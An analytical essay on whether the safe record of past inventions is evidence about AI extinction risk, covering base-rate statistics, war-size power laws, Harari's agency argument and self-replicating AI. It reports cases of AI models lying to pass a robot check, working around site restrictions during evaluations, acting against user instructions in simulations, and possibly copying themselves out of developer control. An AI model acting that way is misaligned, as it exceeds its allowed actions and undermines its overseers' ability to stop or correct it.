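Three safe transitions in economic growth are weak evidence partly because there are so few. Inventions are far more numerous, so their record should put a tighter upper limit on estimates of the risk. Suppose people have made 100 major inventions and none caused human extinction. The base rate is then zero, but the next invention could still carry some risk of extinction.

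### A hundred safe inventions

We can ask what level of risk would make the record surprising. If every invention carries the same risk p of catastrophe, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that 100 inventions are all safe is (1 − p)^100.

| Risk per invention | Chance of 100 safe inventions in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.003% |

The "rule of three" sets an upper bound on the risk per case, chosen so that a risk that high would leave a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in the record. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, or about 3% for 100 cases. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high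 as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

An upper bound is not an estimate, though. To get an estimate, a forecaster needs a prior, meaning the probabilities he or she gave to different levels of risk before seeing the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every level from 0% to 100% as equally likely. As Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains, this leads to a simple formula for the next trial after S events in T trials:

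estimated risk = (S + 1) / (T + 2)

With no extinctions in 100 inventions, the estimate is 1/102, or about 1%. Another standard prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to risks near 0% and 100%. With that prior, the estimate is 0.5/101, or about 0.5%.

Both priors are beta distributions. A Beta(a, b) prior works as if the forecaster had already seen a disasters in a + b trials. Laplace's prior adds one imaginary disaster and one imaginary success to the record, while Beta(0.5, 0.5) adds half of each. Since the real record contains no disasters, both estimates are above zero only because of the imaginary ones.

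Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, point out that statisticians choose such priors because they are supposed to have little effect on the result. That holds when there are plenty of events, but when there are none, the prior largely determines the result. Both priors are also unrealistic, because they imply that the first invention had a 50% chance of causing extinction, which nobody believes.

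A forecaster who starts with more realistic views still needs some basis for them. Suppose one person starts by thinking that the risk per invention is 1% and another that it is 0.01%, and each is as confident as if the figure came from 100 earlier trials. After 100 safe inventions, their estimates fall to 0.5% and 0.005%. Both estimates have halved, but they still differ by a factor of 100.

In medicine, related cases can supply the prior. Winkler and colleagues consider a new X-ray dye that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the rate of serious reactions. The old dye caused reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a prior based on that experience lowers the upper bound to 0.11%. There is no older set of inventions, some of which caused extinction, on which to base a similar prior.

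Winkler and colleagues also describe a newborn called Casey, the daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in the same screening program. If the false-positive rate had been zero, as in the record, Casey would certainly have had the disorder. With the rule of three's upper bound for that rate, the chance was only 1.8%, and with the best estimate, which combined the record with expert opinion, it was 5.3%. Someone estimating the risk from the next invention would make the same kind of mistake by using either 0%, the rate in the record, or 3%, which is only an upper bound.

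### What counts as a case

The number 100 depends on how the forecaster groups inventions. Laplace's rule gives 1/12, or about 8%, if the same inventions are grouped into 10 broad categories, and about 0.1% if they are divided into 1,000 separate devices. Freitas-Groff's estimates for past inventions varied partly for this reason.

The choice of time unit causes a similar problem. After a century without a disaster, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one in the next century at 33% if the century counts as a single trial, but at about 50% if each year is a trial. Epoch AI proposes a version of the rule that avoids this inconsistency. Forecasters have no such correction for deciding whether to count the steam engine and the steam locomotive as one invention or two.

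Some of the trials are also unfinished. Nuclear weapons date from the 1940s but could still cause a catastrophe next year, so counting them as one safe invention treats a continuing risk as if it had passed.

All these calculations also assume that the inventions are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their order or labels would not change anyone's probabilities. Suppose we learned that exactly one invention, either one of the 100 or the next one, will cause human extinction. If the inventions are exchangeable, the printing press is as likely to be that invention as the hydrogen bomb, which hardly anyone would accept.

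Suppose that only two of the inventions could have killed everyone and the other 98 could not. The 98 are then irrelevant to the risk from a new invention that could. With two relevant cases, Laplace's rule gives 1/4, or 25%, and the 95% upper bound rises to 78%. Most of the 25% comes from the 50% that the rule assumes at the start, so it isn't a sign of great danger. Two cases are too few to change a forecaster's starting estimate much. To use the long record as evidence about AI, an optimist has to argue that AI resembles the 98.

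Only survivors can compile the record, so anyone counting past extinctions of humanity will count none, however high the risk was. Cirillo and Taleb, in *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, note that a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented their own discussion of the history of war. This problem affects smaller disasters much less, since people live to record them.

### Outcomes of a new kind

Pessimists fear a kind of harm that no invention has caused before. There is a standard way to estimate how often new kinds turn up, devised by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good:

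chance that the next observation is of a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / total observations

Suppose a birdwatcher in a wood has seen 30 sparrows, 12 pigeons, 6 crows, 1 heron and 1 kingfisher. Two of these species have appeared only once in 50 sightings, so the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 2/50, or 4%. This works because if we remove one sighting at random, the other 49 will include that species unless we removed the heron or the kingfisher, which happens 2 times in 50.

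A forecaster could likewise sort the 100 inventions by the worst kind of harm each has done. If three kinds had occurred only once each, the next invention would have about a 3% chance of causing a new kind. But this estimate depends on how broadly the forecaster defines a kind. It is zero if every harm counts as "an accident" and 100% if each invention's harm counts as its own kind. A new kind of harm also need not be fatal.

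The birdwatcher's 4% applies only to the same wood. It would be useless on another continent, where most of the species could be new. Pessimists think AI puts humanity in an equally unfamiliar situation, and we can't use the Good-Turing estimate to determine whether they are right.

### When the largest event outweighs the rest

Smaller disasters are a guide to larger ones only if their sizes follow a pattern that continues. The best-known candidate is a power law. If m is the smallest size to which the law applies, then

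chance that an event exceeds x = (m / x)^α

The exponent α (alpha) controls how quickly large events become rare. If an event exceeds some size, the chance that it also exceeds ten times that size is 10^(−α), whatever the starting size. This is 10% when α is 1 and 32% when α is 0.5. The table compares these two power laws with a thin-tailed distribution, an exponential with an average of 1 million deaths. Each row starts from a disaster known to have killed more than 1 million people.

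| Distribution | Over 10 million deaths | Over 100 million | Over 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, α = 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 0.5 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
| Thin-tailed | 0.01% | about 1 in 10^43 | far smaller still |

Human height is thin-tailed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines a United States where height instead follows a power law with the same average. About 180 million people would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand of them would probably miss the giants and badly underestimate the average.

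War sizes are much more like this than like real heights. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset fitted a curve to the larger wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It implies an α of about 0.53, so a war that reaches a given size has about a 30% chance of growing to ten times that size. The median war caused 7,900 battle deaths, while the Second World War caused more than 16 million.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) explain enormous wars as the result of a few large yearly rises in deaths in a row. In wars since 1946, a tenfold or even hundredfold rise in deaths from one year to the next was about as likely as an equally large fall. Models without this escalation could not reproduce the sizes of real wars. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states remained at risk of escalating.

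Nobody has shown that harm from inventions follows a power law. A boiler explosion only harms people nearby, whereas an escaped germ can keep spreading. A long record of boiler explosions would therefore be a poor guide to the worst a germ could do, even if both had killed similar numbers so far.

If n past events and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are the same size, each has the same chance of being the largest. The next event therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of setting a record, whatever the shape of the distribution. After 100 events, that is about 1%. The shape does affect how far a new record exceeds the old one. A new record for human height usually beats the old one by a few centimeters. If disaster sizes follow a power law with an α of 0.5, a new record has a 32% chance of being more than ten times as large as the old one, so the worst disaster so far is a poor guide to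 the worst possible one.

### The dispute over the long peace

There have been few large wars between states since 1945, a period historians call the long peace. People disagree about whether the world has become safer or has been lucky, a problem similar to that of the safe inventions.

Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested the luck explanation on 95 wars. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then kept each war's start date and repeatedly reassigned the wars' sizes at random, as if nothing had changed in 1945. About 62% of these simulated histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet as the real one.

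The peace since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset compares this to asking how many times in a row a coin must land tails before the pattern looks unusual. In his model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century.

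The risk of war may still have changed, since Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He told Nautilus that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might shorten the wait. Other statisticians have found changes with different methods. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modeled wars of all sizes rather than focusing on the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a change for the better. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, found changes including one in the early to mid-19th century.

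Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, is the best-known critic of people who find the long peace reassuring. He uses the term "black swan" for an extreme event that past experience gave people no reason to expect. Seeing a thousand white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, because a single black one would refute the claim. In the same way, Cirillo and Taleb argue, it takes much more data to establish that violence has fallen than that it has risen. As a warning, they cite the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in 1858, just before the most murderous century in history, that war was steadily declining and that Europe had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace.

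Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Wars that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied widely, so sixty years without one was weak evidence that the frequency of such wars had changed.

Cirillo and Taleb also estimated an α of about 0.67. When α is 1 or less, the average event is infinitely large, which is impossible for wars because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population lay at infinity, fitted a power law, and converted the result back. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, they estimated a true average of about 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the data. But the deadliest conflict in their data killed 19%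 of humanity, so part of this higher average comes from assuming that the pattern continues beyond that size.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* argues that violence has declined, answered an earlier essay by Taleb with *Fooled by Belligerence*. He writes that the long peace is a fact about the past, and that his book never called major wars impossible. But he doubts that the peace was luck, because wars between great powers had fallen to almost none, conquest had nearly vanished, armies had shortened military service, and rich countries had stopped planning for war with one another. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since weakened some of this evidence.

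Pinker accepts that wars could become less likely while the worst possible war becomes more destructive. Cirillo and Taleb reply that it makes no sense to say violence has fallen if the risk of extreme wars may not have fallen, because extreme wars largely determine the average. They are right about the average number of deaths, but Pinker's evidence still bears on the separate question of how often France and Germany will fight.

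Pinker makes a novelty claim, that relations between great powers changed so much after 1945 that the old frequency of war no longer applies. Cirillo and Taleb are right that the number of wars alone cannot establish this. Pinker's case depends on what governments stopped doing, much as the case that AI is new depends on what AI can do.

Pinker also warns against planning for every disaster someone can imagine. People predicted that nuclear terrorism would occur by 1990, 2000, 2005 and 2010, and those who expect the worst can always answer "Just you wait!" The black swan argument has the same weakness if pessimists use it alone. It explains why a safe record is limited evidence of safety, but it applies equally to every other technology with a safe record.

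### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An unlikely catastrophe may still matter more than everything else in a decision. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from rare catastrophes is unlimited and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. He called this result the "dismal theorem."

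The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. In this simplified example, the harm grows tenfold each time people lose nine tenths of what they have left.

| Income left | Units of harm | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: probability × harm | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
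| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.0000001% | 0.000001 |

The worst outcomes add almost nothing to the total with the thin tail, but with the fat tail each further row adds 0.1, so the total grows without limit.

Weitzman argues that the tail is fat because people have to learn about a risk from limited data. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. Someone who knows its average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) should expect a value more than five standard deviations above average about once in 3.5 million cases. Someone who has to estimate both from ten measurements should expect a value that far above the estimated average about once in 2,000 cases, because those measurements may understate the spread. Weitzman calls this "tail fattening".

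The economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. The theorem requires people to be risk-averse enough, and the tail to be fat enough, that harm grows at least as fast as probability falls. The total also becomes finite if there is a limit to how bad outcomes can be, though it then depends on where one sets that limit. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

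The basic idea is useful for AI because a decision about AI could depend mostly on outcomes that nobody has observed. But the theorem is about how much a small probability should count in a decision, and it provides no evidence that the probability is large.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Forecasters can also calculate a risk from theory, without a record of similar cases, and the answer is sometimes tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a figure at face value, because the argument behind it may be mistaken:

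risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

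Serious mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.

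Physicists worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more of it. A safety analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion per year, but its reasoning had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

The analysis relied partly on the survival of the Earth and the Moon despite natural collisions, but it overlooked the fact that only people on surviving planets can make this argument. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw. Their corrected risk estimate was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean the collider was dangerous.

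*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of odds below 1 in 10^40 for a black hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. No argument is reliable enough to justify that figure as an overall probability. Physicists can reduce the problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion, as they did for this collider, because a disaster would then require every argument to fail.

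The method's weak point is that it requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody knows what figure to use for the Large Hadron Collider, and a critic who picks a high one can make almost anything look dangerous. They also accept that some tiny probabilities are trustworthy, such as the odds of winning a lottery.

The same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. Suppose someone has an argument that superhuman AI is 99.9% likely to cause extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 20% if it were, the overall probability of extinction is about 92%.

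The 1% estimate from 100 safe inventions also depends on the argument that AI belongs with those inventions. If there is an even chance that it does not, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is 5.5%. If the risk would be 1% even if AI does not belong with them, the overall risk stays at 1%. The 1% estimate comes from the record of inventions, but the even chance and the 10% do not.

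## Is AI an agent in a way no earlier technology was?

A forecaster can apply the record of 100 safe inventions to AI only if AI belongs in the same class. Yuval Noah Harari argues that it does not, because AI, unlike earlier inventions, can act for itself. He made this case in his book *Nexus* (2024) and again at Davos in January 2026.

### Harari's claim and Margaryan's reply

Harari told Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that every earlier technology was a tool in human hands. People with a printing press still decided what to print, and people with an atom bomb still decided which cities to bomb, but an AI can start to make such decisions itself. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for Barnes & Noble, Harari adds that AI can also invent. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. In his Davos talk, published in full in Digital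 Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or kill someone.

This is the pessimists' argument from novelty, based only on agency. Harari adds that something able to decide for itself may take power from the people who rely on it. His premise about earlier technologies is not quite true. A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and nobody chooses the victim. James Watt's steam engines had a governor, a pair of spinning balls that automatically closed a valve when the engine ran too fast. Harari could answer that a person decided the response beforehand, by laying the mine or building the governor. But then his claim is about how much people decide beforehand, which is a matter of degree.

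Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls Harari's view erroneous but increasingly dominant. Margaryan, a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, argues roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct, and reflects on itself.
2. Machines cannot currently do these things.
3. So AI is a tool, however advanced.
4. People who call it an agent take agency away from human beings and credit it to machines, when it really belongs to whoever designs and controls them.

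Her last point, about responsibility, is a good one. A reviewer of *Nexus* in Australian Book Review makes a similar point about Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The reviewer blames both the politicians who handed their compassion and diligence over to an algorithm and the people who wrote the code.

But a machine can harm its user without having any intentions. In 1944 the American submarine Tang sank after one of its own torpedoes ran in a circle and struck it. To predict what an AI system will do, a forecaster needs to know which actions it selects and whether people can stop it. Whether it reflects on itself matters only if that affects its actions or people's ability to stop it. Margaryan also writes that AI should stay firmly under human control. Pessimists agree but worry that it won't.

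Whether AI is called a tool or an agent matters less than either side suggests. In 2023, Harari called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). He later stopped calling it a tool, but he was still describing the same property.

### Four grades of agency

We can ask how much people delegate to an AI system, rather than whether it is an agent or a tool. The examples below involve the commuter from earlier sections, who now has to get to a meeting.

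| Grade | Example | What people settle | What the system selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The thermostat in the train | The temperature and the response to it | Nothing |
| Planning | An app that finds the quickest route | The destination and the possible roads and trains | The route |
| Open-ended work | An assistant with the instruction "get me to the meeting on time" | The final goal | Intermediate goals as well as steps, such as finding a taxi or persuading the client to start later |
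| Goals of its own | An assistant that also saves up money for a purpose nobody gave it | Nothing about that purpose | The final goal too |

Software that plans is decades old. In the 1950s the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that learned to beat him, though he had given it the rules and the goal of winning.

In open-ended work, unlike in planning, nobody lists the options beforehand. Suppose a commuter asks an AI assistant to make sure they aren't late for a client meeting. The commuter may be glad if the assistant books a taxi but unhappy if it lies to the client to delay the meeting. The commuter set the goal but never considered lying as a way to reach it.

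Harari's best-known examples belong to the middle grades. According to Australian Book Review, he cites an algorithm that beat the world's Go champion with an unprecedented strategy, and the language model GPT-4, which lied to get past a website's test for robots. The Go program planned toward a goal its developers had set. GPT-4 was closer to open-ended work, because it lied to finish a task. At Davos, Harari went further and said that AI agents can "acquire the will to survive". If he means that they value survival for its own sake, he is claiming that they have a goal of their own, and that claim needs different evidence.

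### The grade that AI had reached by late 2026

The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete is one sign of open-ended work. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, explains how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then calculates the task length at which an AI system would succeed half the time. For GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

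The figure has risen quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts it at about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours.

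METR added much longer tasks for its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

METR stresses that these figures measure how difficult a task is, not how long a system can act alone. A system may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The figures are still relevant to agency. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The person who sets such a task cannot list the steps, so the system has to choose what to do next.

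Models do worse when nobody can check the result automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So current systems can choose intermediate goals over a long task, but they often choose badly when the task calls for judgment. Their poor judgment is a reason to expect less useful work from them, but it does not prevent accidents.

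There is also evidence of how models respond to obstacles. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites and systems that nobody had intended. In most of them, Claude could not finish its task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

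Careless instructions may explain these cases. According to a Korean summary of the report on the PyTorchKR forum (2026), Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by clearly stating which actions and targets were allowed, and adds that people give AI systems ambiguous tasks every day. Both points fit open-ended work, where a person can't foresee every step they should forbid.

None of this required the system to have its own goal. Anthropic's September assessment covered four more serious incidents during security tests, in which Claude worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and it has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

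The evidence for the highest grade comes mainly from simulations. Researchers at Anthropic have seen models act on their own motives against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model or to influence an evaluation. Such tests can show that this behavior is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use. By late 2026, AI could clearly do open-ended work, and it had shown signs of having its own goals under artificial conditions.

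But a pessimist's argument does not require AI to have the highest grade of agency. Staying switched on and acquiring resources, which Malo Bourgon warned of in the Canadian Parliament, would be intermediate goals. In the October cases, too, Claude was doing a task that a person had set when it worked around a restriction.

### Earlier fears of autonomous technology

Writers worried about machines escaping control long before any machine could do open-ended work. They did not all fear the same thing, though optimists could cite their worries as more examples of false alarms.

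The English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He argued that people were improving machines with each generation, much as breeders improve animals, and making them more self-regulating. He wrote that humans would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He called for people to destroy every machine, though readers have disagreed about how serious he was. In his letter, machines gain power collectively over many generations because people come to depend on them, not because any individual machine plots against its owner.

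The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a different case in *La Technique* (1954), which appeared in English as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant all the methods that people adopt because they are efficient, including management and propaganda as well as machines. He argued that once a more efficient method exists, anyone who refuses it loses out to those who accept it, so people have less and less real choice about which methods to use. The political theorist Langdon Winner developed related ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), including "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, a school might start to value whatever its tests can measure.

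Ellul's argument would work even if every machine did exactly what its user directed. Cars in 1954 went where their drivers steered them. But as more people drove, shops and jobs moved to places that people could reach only by car, and it became harder to live without one, though nobody directed the change as a whole.

Ellul's claim is about whole technical systems, while Harari's is about a single artifact that selects its own actions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. If companies feel forced to deploy AI because their competitors do, that supports Ellul's claim, even if the AI does exactly what they ask. A model working around a restriction during a test is evidence about the model, even if its developer is free to stop using it. The two problems can make each other worse, because a company under competitive pressure may keep using a system it would otherwise withdraw.

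Norbert Wiener came much closer to the present alarm in a 1960 article in *Science*, where he discussed machines that learn and that act too quickly for people to intervene. He warned that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. One of his examples was Goethe's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which an apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* identifies the same 1797 poem as a guiding metaphor of Harari's book.

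Samuel, whose checkers program was one of Wiener's examples, answered him in *Science* the same year, arguing that a machine has no will and that any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer. Margaryan's position is similar, but Samuel's version is harder to defend today. Developers now train models on huge amounts of data and do not write out the rules that determine each action; nobody at Anthropic, for example, wrote an instruction to work around restrictions.

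These writers show that the alarm is old, which undermines anyone who presents the fear itself as a response to recent events. But they add little to the optimists' list of failed predictions. Butler predicted that machines would reduce people to the position of horses. That has not happened in more than 160 years, but he set no date. Ellul and Winner were not mainly predicting extinction, and people who try to live without a smartphone experience some of what they described. Wiener's warning applied only to machines that could learn and act quickly in the world, and in 1960 the best example was a program that played checkers. Such machines hardly existed for decades, so the lack of a disaster in that time is weak evidence against his warning.

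If anything, the October report slightly supports Wiener, because he described this kind of failure long before it occurred. But he also expected the harm to grow with the machine's power, and the cases in the report did little damage.

Harari's answer to the older alarms is weaker. He conceded in 2023, as Taylor reports, that people had given similar warnings about steam engines and airplanes and that "in the end it was okay". But he argued, like Yudkowsky and Soares, that people might not survive their mistakes this time. That argument would apply to any sufficiently dangerous technology, whether or not it was an agent.

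### Employees, mercenaries and elephants

Machines with their own aims would be new, but people have relied on other beings with their own aims for thousands of years. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves. He wrote that an owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together.

Employees are by far the most common case. A shopkeeper who leaves an assistant alone with the till trusts someone who may prefer to keep the money. Some assistants steal, but shops survive because the owner can count the cash, dismiss the thief and call the police. The audits and limits on access that Kapoor and Narayanan propose for AI closely resemble these precautions.

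Harari says leaders understand that human mercenaries can turn on their employers but ignore this danger when they plan to fight wars with AI. His example at Davos was Vortigern, a fifth-century king of the Britons who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his northern enemies. They won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it over. Harari admits the story is part myth. Better-documented mercenaries behaved in different ways. Carthage's hired soldiers rebelled over unpaid wages in 241 BC and lost after more than three years of war. In 1792, hundreds of Swiss guards died defending the French king's palace.

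Palace guards are the clearest example of the problem, because a guard strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove one. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder. In Egypt the mamluks, soldiers the sultans had bought as slaves, seized power in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years. Harari told Gardels that powerful subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, but no democratic revolution ever toppled one.

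As a base rate, this has the same fault as the racehorse example, because Harari leaves out the years in which guards did their jobs. A full count would probably show that betrayal was rare in any one year but common over the life of an empire.

Working animals also have aims of their own, but they almost never take over. War elephants in ancient armies sometimes panicked and trampled their own side. According to the Roman historian Livy, some drivers carried a chisel and a mallet to kill an elephant they could no longer control. A frightened elephant could lose a battle, but it could not plan a campaign or learn what the chisel was for, whereas the Praetorians knew what the emperor could do to them and acted first.

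Delegation therefore becomes dangerous when an agent with different aims can also understand and defeat the precautions of whoever is in charge. Present AI systems are somewhere between the elephant and the guard. They can find ways around some restrictions, but in October Anthropic could still disconnect them. Harari thinks humans and AI may eventually switch positions. He points out that horses can see people trade them for gold coins but cannot understand money, and he expects AI to create financial systems that are just as far beyond us.

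AI also differs from human agents in ways that help its owners. Developers can, at least in part, examine a model's internals, run it through a thousand rehearsals, and retrain it if it fails, none of which a king could do with a guard. The advantage is limited, because Anthropic's own testing before release did not reveal the behavior in the more serious incidents. But a king had a fair idea of what his guards wanted, because he wanted much the same things. People cannot use their own motives in this way to guess what an AI system would do with more power.

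### How much of the claim survives

AI systems are the first artifacts that can choose intermediate goals during long tasks, including goals their users never considered and would have forbidden. But Harari is wrong that AI is the first technology to act without a person's decision, and he has not shown that current systems have goals of their own in ordinary use.

This is enough to weaken the argument from 100 safe inventions. A printing press cannot look for ways around its owner's restrictions, so its safe record is no evidence of what a system with that ability will do when it is restricted. Human agents provide more relevant evidence, although nobody has compiled it into a base rate. That evidence suggests that people can usually rely on agents whose work they can check and whom they can dismiss, and that rulers were most at risk from agents they could no longer remove. Corporations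 and states are also agents, and they have far more power than any palace guard.

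## What do germs, invasive species and computer worms show about self-copying AI?

Unlike the palace guards who could overthrow a ruler, an AI system might be able to copy itself, because a model is mostly a large file of numbers, its weights, that any powerful enough computer can run. If copies reached machines outside the developer's control, disconnecting the original would no longer remove the system. Pessimists say this is one of the features that set AI apart from earlier technologies. But germs, invasive species and computer worms also copy themselves, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat "less novel than it seems".

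### What copying adds to a hazard

The harm from a germ depends on how many copies of it exist. That number can keep rising long after an accidental release, so even a small release can cause a disaster. It may also be impossible to undo, because a clean-up has to reach every copy. Smallpox is the only human disease people have eradicated, and that took a worldwide vaccination campaign.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy makes before it dies or someone removes it. If R is 2, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten generations. If R is 0.9, one copy leads to about 10 in total, counting itself, before the line dies out. People can therefore end an outbreak by keeping R below 1 for long enough, without destroying every copy at once.

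An outbreak can die out by luck even when R is above 1. Suppose each copy has a 60% chance of making two new copies and a 40% chance of making none, so that R is 1.2. A single release will still die out two times in three. It would be unsurprising for three releases in a row to die out, with a chance of about 30%, even though each was able to spread. But with ten separate releases, the chance that they all die out is (2/3)^10, or less than 2%.

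Copies that do spread eventually run short of something they need. The logistic equation describes this:

growth in the number of copies = r × N × (1 − N/K)

N is the current number of copies, r is the growth rate while copies are rare, and K is the largest number that the surroundings can support. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the copies multiply as if there were no limit. When N reaches half of K, each copy produces new ones at half the original rate, and growth stops when N reaches K. There is always such a limit, but it protects people only if it is low enough. For a weed, K depends on how much suitable land there is, and for a computer worm, it is the number of machines the worm can infect.

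### Epidemics

A germ that leaves survivors immune gradually runs out of people to infect. If each case infects 3 others at first, infections begin to fall once more than two thirds of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one other person on average. People can also act to lower the number each case infects. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS, a new coronavirus, after about 8,000 known cases, mainly by isolating patients, who rarely infected anyone before they fell ill. People with COVID-19 could infect others before they had symptoms, so isolating the sick was not enough to stop it.

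Most epidemics are small, and a few cause most of the deaths. The table gives rough estimates for five pandemics of respiratory disease.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 50 million | 2.7% |
| Influenza, 1957–58 | 1.1 million | 0.04% |
| Influenza, 1968–69 | 1 million | 0.03% |
| Influenza, 2009–10 | 0.3 million | 0.004% |
| COVID-19, 2020–21 | 15 million | 0.2% |

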